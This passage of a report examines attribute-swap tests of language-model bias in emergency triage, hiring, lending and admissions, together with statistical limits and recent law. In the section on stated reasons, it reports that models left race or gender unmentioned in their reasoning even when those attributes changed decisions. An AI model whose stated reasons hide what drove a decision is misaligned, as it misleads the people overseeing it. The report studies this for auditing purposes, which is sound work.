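The last column divides the shift by the standard deviation of the same score among 263 real employees, so it shows how large the shift is compared with ordinary differences between people. The gender swap has a tiny effect, which is above the noise floor on average but below it in 7 of the 37 models.

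A small but very consistent shift can produce a large d_z. If "Joy" lowered patients' urgency scores by an average of 1 point out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between patients, d_z would be −2. If it lowered them by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20, d_z would be only −0.5, though the effect would matter far more to the patients. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend reporting the shift in human standard deviations. A hospital could report the shift in points on its own urgency scale, with d_z beside it to show whether it is distinguishable from noise.

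### A randomization test that no swap could pass

The random-word control that Basu and Chakraborty propose has a threshold that its formula can't reach at realistic flip rates. In the version of March 2026, a vignette counts as a win if

d > average of c(1), …, c(20)

where d is 1 if the real swap changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't, and each c is 1 or 0 in the same way for one of 20 random word substitutions. The win rate, which is the share of vignettes that count as wins, can't exceed the flip rate and so stays far below the required 55%.

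The formula also makes little use of the random substitutions. When the real swap changes the decision, d is 1, and the vignette counts as a win unless all 20 random substitutions change the decision too. A vignette whose decision changes under 19 of the 20 would still count as evidence that the name affected the decision. Basu and Chakraborty report no win rates, so the flaw doesn't affect their published flip rates, but anyone who copies the test would get a misleading result.

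The threshold makes sense in the test's original form. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) designed the test in *ICE* to check whether the words an explanation method highlights matter to a model's prediction. They keep only the highlighted words, measure how much of the prediction's score remains, and repeat this with 50 random sets of words. If the highlighted words do better than 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. Words no better than random ones should win about half the time, so the 55% threshold is slightly above chance. The version for decisions replaced the score with a yes-or-no flip, and most comparisons became ties, which count as losses.

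Counting ties as half, as the Leak-Rate does, would restore 50% as the chance level, provided that the tester compares the swap with one random substitution at a time. The win rate would then be

win rate = 50% + (flip rate of the swap − flip rate of the random substitutions) / 2

If a swap changes 20% of decisions and random substitutions change 5%, the swap would score 57.5%. But this score contains no more information than the two flip rates.

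If the system reports probabilities, the original test avoids this problem. For each note, the tester measures how much changing the name changes the probability of "urgent" and counts how many of the 20 random substitutions change it less. This shows whether the name has a larger effect than other small changes, but the tester still needs the signed comparison to find out whether it makes an "urgent" rating more or less likely.

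## What swap tests have found in consequential decisions

Basu and Chakraborty ran swap tests on an unusually wide range of decisions. In February 2026 they gave 11 models short invented cases from ten domains, including finance, hiring, lending, healthcare and criminal justice, and asked for a decision from a fixed list. Each case had two versions that differed in one of three ways:

- Demographic swaps changed the person's name or another sign of identity.
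- Authority swaps changed the source of a claim, for example from a Harvard Medical School study to a community college study.
- Framing swaps restated a fact, for example from "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died".

Demographic swaps changed 2.2% of decisions on average, authority swaps 5.8% and framing swaps 5.0%. Finance had the highest rates, at 22.6% for authority swaps and 20.4% for framing swaps. The next highest rate was 10.9%, for authority swaps in hiring.

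Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographics. But finance accounts for 51 of the 140 changed decisions. Without it, the average rates of changed decisions are 1.9% for demographic swaps, 3.9% for authority and 3.3% for framing, so the order is the same but the gaps are only 1 to 2 points. Authority and framing swaps also tend to replace more words than name swaps do. The control pairs changed only punctuation or a single word, so they don't measure how often a longer neutral rewording would change a decision.

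The samples are also small. The benchmark contains 3,000 cases, but for these results each model answered only about 300, or 10 for each combination of domain and swap. The table gives the flip rates in per cent, and its last column shows the overall rate when a fixed rule makes the decision, a remedy that Basu and Chakraborty tried on nine of the models.

| Model | Demographic | Authority | Framing | Overall | Overall, with fixed rule |
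| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
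| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 2.5 |

A demographic rate of 2.0% means two changed decisions out of 100, so most differences between neighbouring models could be chance. The paper says that demographics were never a model's weakest point, but they were for GPT-OSS-120B, by only one decision. It also doesn't report which way the decisions changed, so the rates don't show whether any group did worse.

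Invented cases may understate how often demographic swaps change decisions. Basu and Chakraborty built another 300 cases from real criminal records in the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica published to examine a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of 200 demographic swaps on these cases, compared with an average of 3.7% for all 11 models on the invented criminal cases. However, this compares one model with an average of 11, and the real cases may also have been closer calls, which would raise the instability floor.

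Mayilvaghanan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that score the quality of call-centre conversations and found flip rates between 5.4% and 13%.

### Are an analyst's credentials irrelevant?

One of the finance cases describes a company with revenue of $285 million and growth of 28%. The shares are called a strong buy by JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector in one version and by a retail investor's blog in the other. The model recommended buying in the first version and holding in the second. Basu and Chakraborty count this as a fault because the company's figures are the same in both.

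But the rating is itself evidence, and its value depends on who gives it. If the analyst's ratings are right more often than the blogger's, then by Bayes' rule hers should move the decision further. Her extra influence is undue only if it is larger than the difference in their track records justifies, and the test doesn't include those records. Similarly, a reader who can't see the methods of the two medical studies may reasonably give some weight to the institution.

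Framing swaps give clearer evidence of error, because "95% survive" and "5% die" describe the same result. The 20.4% for framing in finance is therefore more worrying than the 22.6% for authority. The framing figure still doesn't measure only error, because the category also includes positive and negative descriptions, which are harder to make exactly equivalent than percentages.

### Extraction followed by a fixed rule

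The remedy takes the decision away from the model. For a loan application it works as follows:

1. The model fills in a form with fixed fields: credit (good, fair or poor), employment (stable or unstable), debt relative to income (low, medium or high) and the purpose of the loan.
2. A short program adds up points, with 2 for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt.
3. The program approves the loan if the total is at least 2.

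The form has no field for the applicant's name, so the name can affect the decision only by changing how the model fills in the other fields.

Flip rates fell in seven of the nine models. Kimi K2.5's rate fell the most, from 5.5% to no changes in 473 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 1.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. Basu and Chakraborty think GPT-5.2 probably filled in the forms inconsistently, in which case the rule would pass the inconsistency on to the decision. The increase may be partly chance, because 3.7% is only 11 decisions out of 300. Several models also answered many more cases with the rule than without it, so the two columns don't always describe the same cases.

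The results varied by domain. With the rule, no hiring decisions changed and fewer than 1% of healthcare decisions did. In finance, the rates for authority and framing swaps roughly halved, to about 10%. In education, however, the share of decisions changed by framing swaps rose from zero to 16.3%, and the share changed by authority swaps rose from 0.9% to 12.2%.

A likely reason is that the admissions form includes a field for how well the applicant fits the programme. Filling it in requires judgement rather than copying out a fact, so a prestigious name can still influence it, and a fixed cut-off can turn a small change in one field into a different decision. Basu and Chakraborty similarly recommend the rule for decisions with objective criteria and continued monitoring where the criteria are subjective.

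They also rewrote the extraction instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after finding where framing still affected the extraction. The number of changed decisions fell from 5 to 4 out of 300, far too small a difference to show that the rewriting helped. They report no accuracy figures for any of the rules, so a bank that adopts this method also has to check that the decisions are accurate.

### Emergency medicine

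Omar and colleagues published a much larger medical test in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and varied 31 sociodemographic labels while keeping the clinical facts the same. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. In that summary, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at about six to seven times the rate for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled high-income.

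According to the summary, clinical guidelines did not support these differences. Some labels could still matter for care, since a doctor might admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover from an injury. Differences based on income are harder to justify, because income doesn't change whether a patient needs a scan.

Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times and, as Bellibatlu and colleagues report, found no significant difference between the runs. This supports comparing average rates, but it doesn't show that each patient would get the same recommendation twice, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

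Young and Matthews had five models assign triage levels, at temperature 0, to 9,346 pairs of notes based on real records from a Boston hospital. The patient was a woman in one note and a man in the other, with a matching first name. The net effect in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the percentage in which the man did, calculated from the flip rates and ratios that Young and Matthews report. A negative number means that men got the less urgent level more often.

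| Model | Flip rate (%) | Net effect (points) | Net effect with fairness instruction (points) | Flip rate without name, age and gender (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 0.5 | −4.2 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 63.5 |

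Nemotron changed the level in 44% of pairs, but most of those changes cancelled out. DeepSeek changed it in only 12% but had the largest net effect. A hospital that chose between these two models by flip rate alone would pick DeepSeek, which has the stronger bias against women, although Nemotron's instability would be a good reason to reject that model too.

The last column shows the instability floor for notes without name, age and gender. With those details removed, the two notes in a pair are identical, so any remaining changes are chance variation. Young and Matthews instead present the removal as a remedy that worked for some models and failed for others. DeepSeek's floor is almost the same as its flip rate with the swap, even though the swap clearly tilted its decisions against women. This is an example of the problem described earlier, in which a flip rate at the floor hides an effect.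 Gemini's floor is close to zero, so most of its changes probably came from the swap.

Removing the details keeps the stated name and gender from affecting the level, but it also removes age, which is medically relevant. The models' agreement with the hospital's own levels fell from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini and from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The fairness instruction was to consider only clinical severity and ignore demographics. It reduced Gemini's net effect and hardly changed DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1 Nano had almost no net effect without the instruction, but with it the net effect was 4.2 points against men, and the flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. A hospital can't assume such an instruction is harmless.

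The tilt was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Part of this could be medically justified, since men have a higher risk of heart disease than women of the same age. However, that difference narrows in old age, while Gemini's tilt across all complaints shifted against women with age. Among patients under 45, men got the less urgent level slightly more often, but among those over 65, women got it about twice as often as men.

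DeepSeek also looks fair by another common measure. Among patients it placed at the same level, the shares of women and men the hospital had admitted or transferred differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At level 3, both were 43%. A check that only compares outcomes between groups would therefore have missed gender's effect on the levels DeepSeek assigned. The similar rates may mean that DeepSeek's use of gender partly reflects real differences in admission, though human bias could have affected the admissions too.

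Young and Matthews swapped name and gender separately, and conclude that the bias works in opposite ways in two of the models. Changing the stated gender alone was enough to tilt DeepSeek's decisions, but Gemini's tilted against women only when the name changed too. The evidence about Gemini is weak because the change of service mentioned earlier is a likely cause of many of the differences. Three very different edits had nearly the same effect: changing the gender altered 19.2% of Gemini's levels, changing only the name altered 18.5%, and removing both details altered 18.0%.

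They also describe the bias they found as much larger than the 2.1% that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found using more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, but they are comparing a ratio with a percentage. If the Bordeaux figure is a difference in percentage points, it lies between the net effects for Gemini and DeepSeek.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen suggested that women had less need for pain medication than men, and it suggested transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones. Across the three models, sex, ethnicity, income and insurance influenced the answers more than education did.

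None of these results shows how much doctors would change their own decisions if they read the same altered notes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is designed to compare how people and models respond to such changes. It alters the gender, style or format of clinical texts, and both people and models judge whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit or needs further resources. Its developers warn that some changes may hide or play down clinical information, so a different answer isn't necessarily a fault. The human answers help to identify these cases.

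### Hiring

Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that telling a model to ignore demographics largely removed bias from its decisions on short invented scenarios. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task.

Researchers took real information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They used simple and realistic prompts, all of which included one of four anti-bias instructions. The simple prompts contained little else, but the realistic ones also gave a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

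With the simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was at most about 2 percentage points for the four open models (Gemma 2, two versions of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small). Adding Meta's company details raised Mistral's gap to 11 points. The largest gap across all models and settings was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black over white applicants or women over men.

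The answer format also mattered. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The return is less clear for Claude, because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone and Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

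The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they removed it. The anti-bias instruction could also be making the models overcorrect, but these comparisons can't test that because every prompt contained such an instruction.

Removing names from résumés would not have solved the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants with links to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. A college also suggests things other than race, such as prestige, although the researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities.

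Their own remedy changes the numbers inside the model while it runs. These numbers, called activations, form a long list at each layer and token. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about one group and subtracted the average for the other, which gives a direction associated with race or gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

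v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint's position along u. After the change, the activation has the same value along u whichever group the prompt suggests.

The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also reduced the gap between the colleges, which supports the view that race was at least part of what the college names signalled. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

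The study covers a single field of work, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. The direction of the bias might differ for other occupations.

### Loans and university admissions

The most detailed results on lending come from Arcuschin and colleagues, who ran an automated search for influences that models rarely cite. They used 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,500 synthetic university applications and 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job. The table gives the range of statistically significant net effects, in percentage points, and how many of the seven models showed them.

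| Decision | In favour of women | In favour of a racial or ethnic minority | Other effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job interview | 2.8–5.1 (5 models) | 2.7–5.1 (5 models) | Spanish ability, 4.0 (1 model) |
| Loan | 1.5–2.8 (5 models) | 2.0–6.0 (2 models) | Proficient English, 2.1–4.8 (3 models); formal tone, 3.3–4.4 (2 models); minority religion, 3.7 (1 model) |
| University place | 2.6–6.0 (3 models) | 2.6–5.8 (4 models) | None |

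Every reported gender effect favoured women, and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. For loans, the way an application was written could matter more than the applicant's gender. In Gemma 3 27B, a formal tone raised the approval rate by 4.4 points, while the largest gender effect in any model was 2.8 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues used strict tests that discard borderline results, so they probably missed some biases. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for this reason, but the strictness makes the reported sizes more likely to be too high, because a small effect passes a strict test mainly when chance has made it look larger. Stopping early when the evidence looks strong also tends to inflate the sizes. The 95% confidence intervals include zero for a third of the reported biases, so the weakest findings need to be repeated on new applications.

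### Whether the stated reasons mention the attribute

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none, even in the settings with clear gaps in interview rates. They then turned on Claude Sonnet 4's built-in reasoning mode and examined the 63 résumés for which changing the name changed the decision. They found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning for those either.

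Arcuschin and colleagues' search keeps only influences that the model rarely cites, so their results can't show how often models leave an influence unmentioned. The results do show large differences between models. GPT-4.1 mentioned one attribute related to race in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour in admissions, but in loan decisions it often noted the background and called it irrelevant.

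The search counts a model as citing an attribute even if the model only calls it irrelevant, though the attribute may still affect the decision. If a model regularly wrote that religion was irrelevant and then favoured one religion, the search would drop religion from its results. The count of hidden influences is therefore probably too low for a verbose model like Grok. The automatic reader that looks for mentions also makes mistakes, and agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 samples.

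Training a model to reason didn't clearly reduce unstated biases. On loan decisions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had the same number of them as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no such training. A bank can find some faults by reading a model's stated reasons, but only a swap test can show that an unmentioned attribute had no large effect.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the findings only appear to conflict. On loans, Arcuschin and colleagues found gender effects of 1.5 to 2.8 points, which the much smaller test by Basu and Chakraborty could easily have missed. The short invented cases also resemble the simple prompts that showed little bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests, so the low demographic rates may not hold in a real application with pages of detail.

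How reasoning affects bias seems to depend on the task. Reasoning removed the racial gap in one hiring setup, but in Young and Matthews' triage notes, prompting models to reason step by step raised the flip rates of four models to between 47% and 64%. DeepSeek's net effect against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points. The fifth model, Gemini, assigned almost every patient to the most urgent level.

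The direction of the bias is harder to explain because it varied by task. Models favoured women and minorities when choosing applicants for jobs, loans and university places, but two of the five triage models gave women less urgent levels. Young and Matthews also cite an audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, in which models gave worse advice when the prompt contained a name associated with women or racial minorities, and the worst advice for names associated with Black women. Developers may have trained their models against well-known forms of hiring discrimination and overcorrected, while paying less attention to triage and advice, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

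In medicine, the favourable direction isn't always clear. If a model sends Black patients to urgent care more often, they may get help sooner, or they may undergo procedures they don't need. Effect sizes are also hard to compare across studies. The 12-point gap in hiring is a difference in interview rates, while the 22.6% for authority in finance counts changes in both directions, including those due to chance.

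The models tested date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. A more basic limit for the hospital in the chest-pain example is that no study changed a detail as incidental as the first name of the daughter who drove the patient in. Nearly all the swaps changed something about the person being assessed or the evidence in the case. Changing the daughter's name could have a smaller effect than changing the patient's gender, but the hospital would have to run the swap on its own notes to find out.

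## Setting limits for decision-critical outputs

Suppose the hospital runs its swap test and finds that changing the daughter's name to Joy lowers the share of patients marked urgent by 0.3 percentage points. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerance, which is the largest net effect that the user of a system will accept for a given output and attribute. The hospital should set this tolerance before running the test, because it is tempting to choose a limit afterwards that the system already meets.

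A single limit for every output, such as a maximum flip rate of 5%, wouldn't work, partly because the instability floor varies between decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues put it at 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. The caution decision would therefore fail a 5% limit even if no attribute affected it. The intensive-care decision could pass even if the swap denied a place to 2 or 3 patients in every 100, because a flip rate doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against using the floor as a fairness threshold, and note that a model with a floor of zero can still be consistently wrong.

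The number of decisions matters too. A net effect of 0.5 percentage points changes up to 250 decisions a year in an emergency department with 50,000 visits, but only 5 at an employer with 1,000 applicants. Some changes also do more harm than others, since delayed treatment for a heart attack is worse than a missed interview. And an attribute can be allowed in one decision but forbidden in another. For example, a doctor may consider a patient's sex when assessing chest pain, but a lender may not consider an applicant's sex when approving a loan.

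Even for one output, some changes are worse than others. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that an independent clinician define a range of acceptable actions for each case. Their software can then count the changes in which both decisions fall inside that range. If the clinician would accept level 2 or level 3, a change between them is still unequal treatment, but a change to level 4 is also a medical error. A hospital could set a stricter limit for changes that leave the acceptable range. Bellibatlu and colleagues have not yet reported results with this measure.

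### The four-fifths rule and impact ratios

The best-known numerical yardstick for discrimination comes from hiring. US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, and these contain the four-fifths rule. It uses the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on the group. The guidelines allow exceptions to this rule of thumb when the numbers are small or when a smaller gap is statistically and practically significant.

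New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, also uses impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate the ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary.

Both yardsticks compare groups of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. A low ratio therefore prompts a further inquiry into why the rates differ. In an attribute swap, the files are identical apart from the attribute, so qualifications can't explain a gap. The ratio is also a poor guide to how many decisions the swap changes:

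| Selected, original files | Selected, swapped files | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Net effect | Net loss per 10,000 files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41% | 0.82 | Pass | −9 points | 900 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | Fail | −0.5 points | 50 |

The rule passes the swap that deprives 900 people of a place but fails the one that deprives 50. The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the lower row, the rejection rates are 98% and 98.5%, a ratio of 0.995, so the swap would pass if the tester counted rejections. This is a particular problem in triage, where it isn't obvious whether "urgent" or "standard" should count as being selected.

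When the favourable outcome is rare, an employer should limit both the net effect and the ratio. An applicant whose chance of an interview falls from 2% to 1.5% has lost a quarter of that chance, yet a limit of 0.5 percentage points on the net effect would allow it.

### The weakness of "no significant difference"

Another possible limit is that the swap must make no statistically significant difference. Suppose the hospital tests 100 notes and six decisions change, five to less urgent and one to more urgent. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.22, so the system passes. But the best estimate of the net effect is a drop of 4 percentage points in urgent ratings, or 2,000 fewer in 50,000 visits if every note contained the attribute.

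A larger test is harder to pass because it can detect smaller effects. With a million pairs and the same share of discordant pairs, an effect of only 0.05 points would be statistically significant. A hospital that wants its system to pass therefore has a reason to test as few notes as possible.

A model with a true flip rate of 10%, twice Basu and Chakraborty's limit of 5%, would pass one of their 10-case tests 93% of the time. They state that 50 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rate, but the exact binomial test they describe gives only about 38%.

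### Equivalence testing

In equivalence testing, the system fails unless the data show that any effect is small. Drug regulators use equivalence testing for generic medicines. The manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs about as much of the generic drug as of the original, and a small trial that finds no significant difference is not enough. In the United States, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' absorption usually has to lie between 80% and 125%.

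For an attribute swap, the procedure has three steps:

1. Fix the tolerance, for example 0.5 points in either direction.
2. Run the swap test and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the net effect.
3. Pass the system only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance.

The interval is approximately

net effect ± 1.96 × s / √n

where n is the number of pairs and s, as before, is close to the square root of the flip rate. The 95% interval is stricter than the drug regulators' 90%. It limits the risk of passing a system whose true effect is at the edge of the tolerance to 2.5%, instead of 5%.

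The following invented results assume that 6% of pairs are discordant.

| Pairs tested | Net effect (points) | 95% interval | No significant difference? | Within 0.5 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 580 | −1.0 | −3.0 to 1.0 | Pass | Fail |
| 26,000 | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 | Pass | Pass |
| 26,000 | −1.2 | −1.5 to −0.9 | Fail | Fail |
| 102,000 | −0.3 | −0.45 to −0.15 | Fail | Pass |

With 580 pairs, the test is too imprecise to pass the equivalence check, though the true effect might be zero. The hospital needs more notes and can't conclude from this failure that the system is biased.

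### A tolerance for a triage tool

Equivalence testing doesn't supply the tolerance itself. The hospital can derive one by starting from the harm it is trying to prevent. Steps 2 and 3 of this example use invented numbers:

1. The department has 50,000 visits a year.
2. Its doctors estimate that 1 in 50 patients who wrongly lose an urgent rating comes to serious harm.
3. The hospital decides that an irrelevant attribute may put at most 5 patients a year at serious risk in this way.
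4. Five harmed patients correspond to 5 × 50 = 250 changed decisions.
5. The tolerance is 250 / 50,000, or 0.5 percentage points.

The 250 is an upper bound because it assumes that every note contains the attribute. If about half the patients are women, an effect on women of 0.5 points would change about 125 decisions. An effect of the same size for patients with a daughter called Joy would change far fewer, because there are very few of them. It still seems better to use the same tolerance for rare attributes as for common ones. A looser tolerance would expose the few patients concerned to a higher risk than everyone else, and a name stands for many other incidental details that the hospital hasn't tested.

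The tolerance should apply in both directions, since favoring patients whose daughter is called Joy disadvantages those whose daughter is called Ann. It should also apply separately to each important complaint, such as chest pain, so that opposite effects can't cancel out.

The next step is to calculate how many pairs the test needs. For an interval that extends h on either side of the estimate,

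n = 1.96² × s² / h²

With 6% discordant pairs, s² is about 0.06, so an interval of ±0.5 points (h = 0.005) requires 3.84 × 0.06 / 0.000025, or about 9,200 pairs.

That is still too few for a tolerance of 0.5 points. An interval as wide as the tolerance range fits inside it only when the estimate is exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing a system in which the name has no effect, the tester has to replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 1.28, which gives about 25,200 pairs. If the hospital accepted only one seriously harmed patient a year, the tolerance would be 0.1 points and the test would need about 630,000 pairs, more notes than the department writes in 12 years.

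Repeated draws can reduce the number of notes. If the tester runs each version of every note m times and compares the shares marked urgent, then

s² = variance of the effect between notes + average floor / m

If the name affects none of the notes, running each version five times reduces s² from 0.06 to 0.012 and the number of notes needed from 25,200 to about 5,000. The total number of model runs stays the same, but suitable notes are usually harder to obtain than runs. If the effect varies between notes with a standard deviation of 5 points, the test needs about 5,900 notes, because extra runs don't reduce the variation between notes. The tester should average the runs instead of taking a majority vote, because a majority vote would change the system under test.

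The hospital can also reduce the number of notes it needs by testing borderline ones. Suppose that only a fifth of visits are borderline and that the model's decision never changes on the rest. An effect of 0.5 points across all visits is then an effect of 2.5 points among the borderline ones. The hospital can test about 5,000 borderline notes with a tolerance of 2.5 points and get the same assurance as from 25,200 ordinary ones. But it has to check a sample of the supposedly clear cases, since a small effect there would apply to four times as many patients. If it tests only borderline notes without raising the tolerance, the test will be five times stricter than intended.

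### Limits for different uses

The table applies this reasoning to four uses. It is a proposal, not an established standard, and the lists of attributes are only examples.

| Output | Attributes with no permitted role | Attributes that may matter | Harm of a changed decision | Suggested form of limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine: triage level | Relative's name, insurance | Age, sex, limited English | Delayed treatment, possibly death | A tolerance in points for each major complaint, and a range set by doctors for attributes that may matter |
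| Hiring: interview invitation | Race, religion, sex | Experience, languages the job requires | A lost chance of a job | A tolerance in points and a minimum ratio between the invitation rates |
| Lending: loan approval | Race, religion, sex | Income, debts, credit history | A lost home or business, or a debt the borrower can't repay | A tolerance in points, with a separate one for applications near the cut-off |
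| Creative writing: story | Stored facts about the user that the request doesn't need | Names, colours and mood in the request | Predictable or unwanted text | No pass mark, but a comparison of Leak-Rates before a change of model |

For an attribute that may matter, the tolerance doesn't have to be centred on zero. Doctors might decide that the model may mark men with chest pain urgent up to 3 points more often than women of the same age. The whole interval for that swap would then have to lie between 0 and 3 points. An effect of zero would be acceptable, but the doctors could set the lower end above zero if they thought men's higher risk required some difference.

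If the swap raises the interest rate a bank offers on a loan but leaves the approval unchanged, a test of yes-or-no decisions will miss the difference. The bank would also need a limit on the average difference in interest rates.

### What the law requires

None of the laws described here sets a maximum flip rate or net effect. The European Union's AI Act classes several uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2028. Article 9 of the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A tolerance fixed before an equivalence test seems to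 fit this description, but the developer has to choose the number.

US employment discrimination law has two main theories, which Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) explains using criminal records as an example. Disparate treatment means treating applicants with comparable records differently because of their race or national origin. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately excludes one group and isn't job-related and necessary for the business. The four-fifths rule applies to disparate impact. A test that swaps race or sex is closer to disparate treatment, because it compares how a system treats two people with the same qualifications.

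Recent changes mostly concern disparate impact. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the press release *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the opinion would require plaintiffs to show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and to identify an equally effective practice with less unequal results. Employers would only have to show that the practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose.

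The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected, pointing to the biases that AI hiring tools can contain. On 16 October 2026, the EEOC sent for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the agency expected to complete the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027.

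Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims despite these steps. As The National Law Review points out, the opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision, and the liability comes from Title VII itself. A swap test might help plaintiffs meet the stricter requirement on causation, for example by showing that changing only a postcode changes the decision.

Disparate treatment remains unlawful, so an employer whose system rejects a résumé after a change of name can't rely on the retreat from disparate impact. But disparate treatment claims normally require proof of intent, and it is not settled how courts will apply that requirement to a language model.

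Colorado has replaced its AI law. The 2024 version, which never took effect, would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and an annual impact assessment. The new law contains neither requirement, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. The new law also drops a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed violations through their own testing.

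Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, lending and health care. Organisations that use such a system must notify the people affected. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law sets no numerical limit on disparities, but users and developers can be liable under existing state discrimination law, and complying with the act is no defence.

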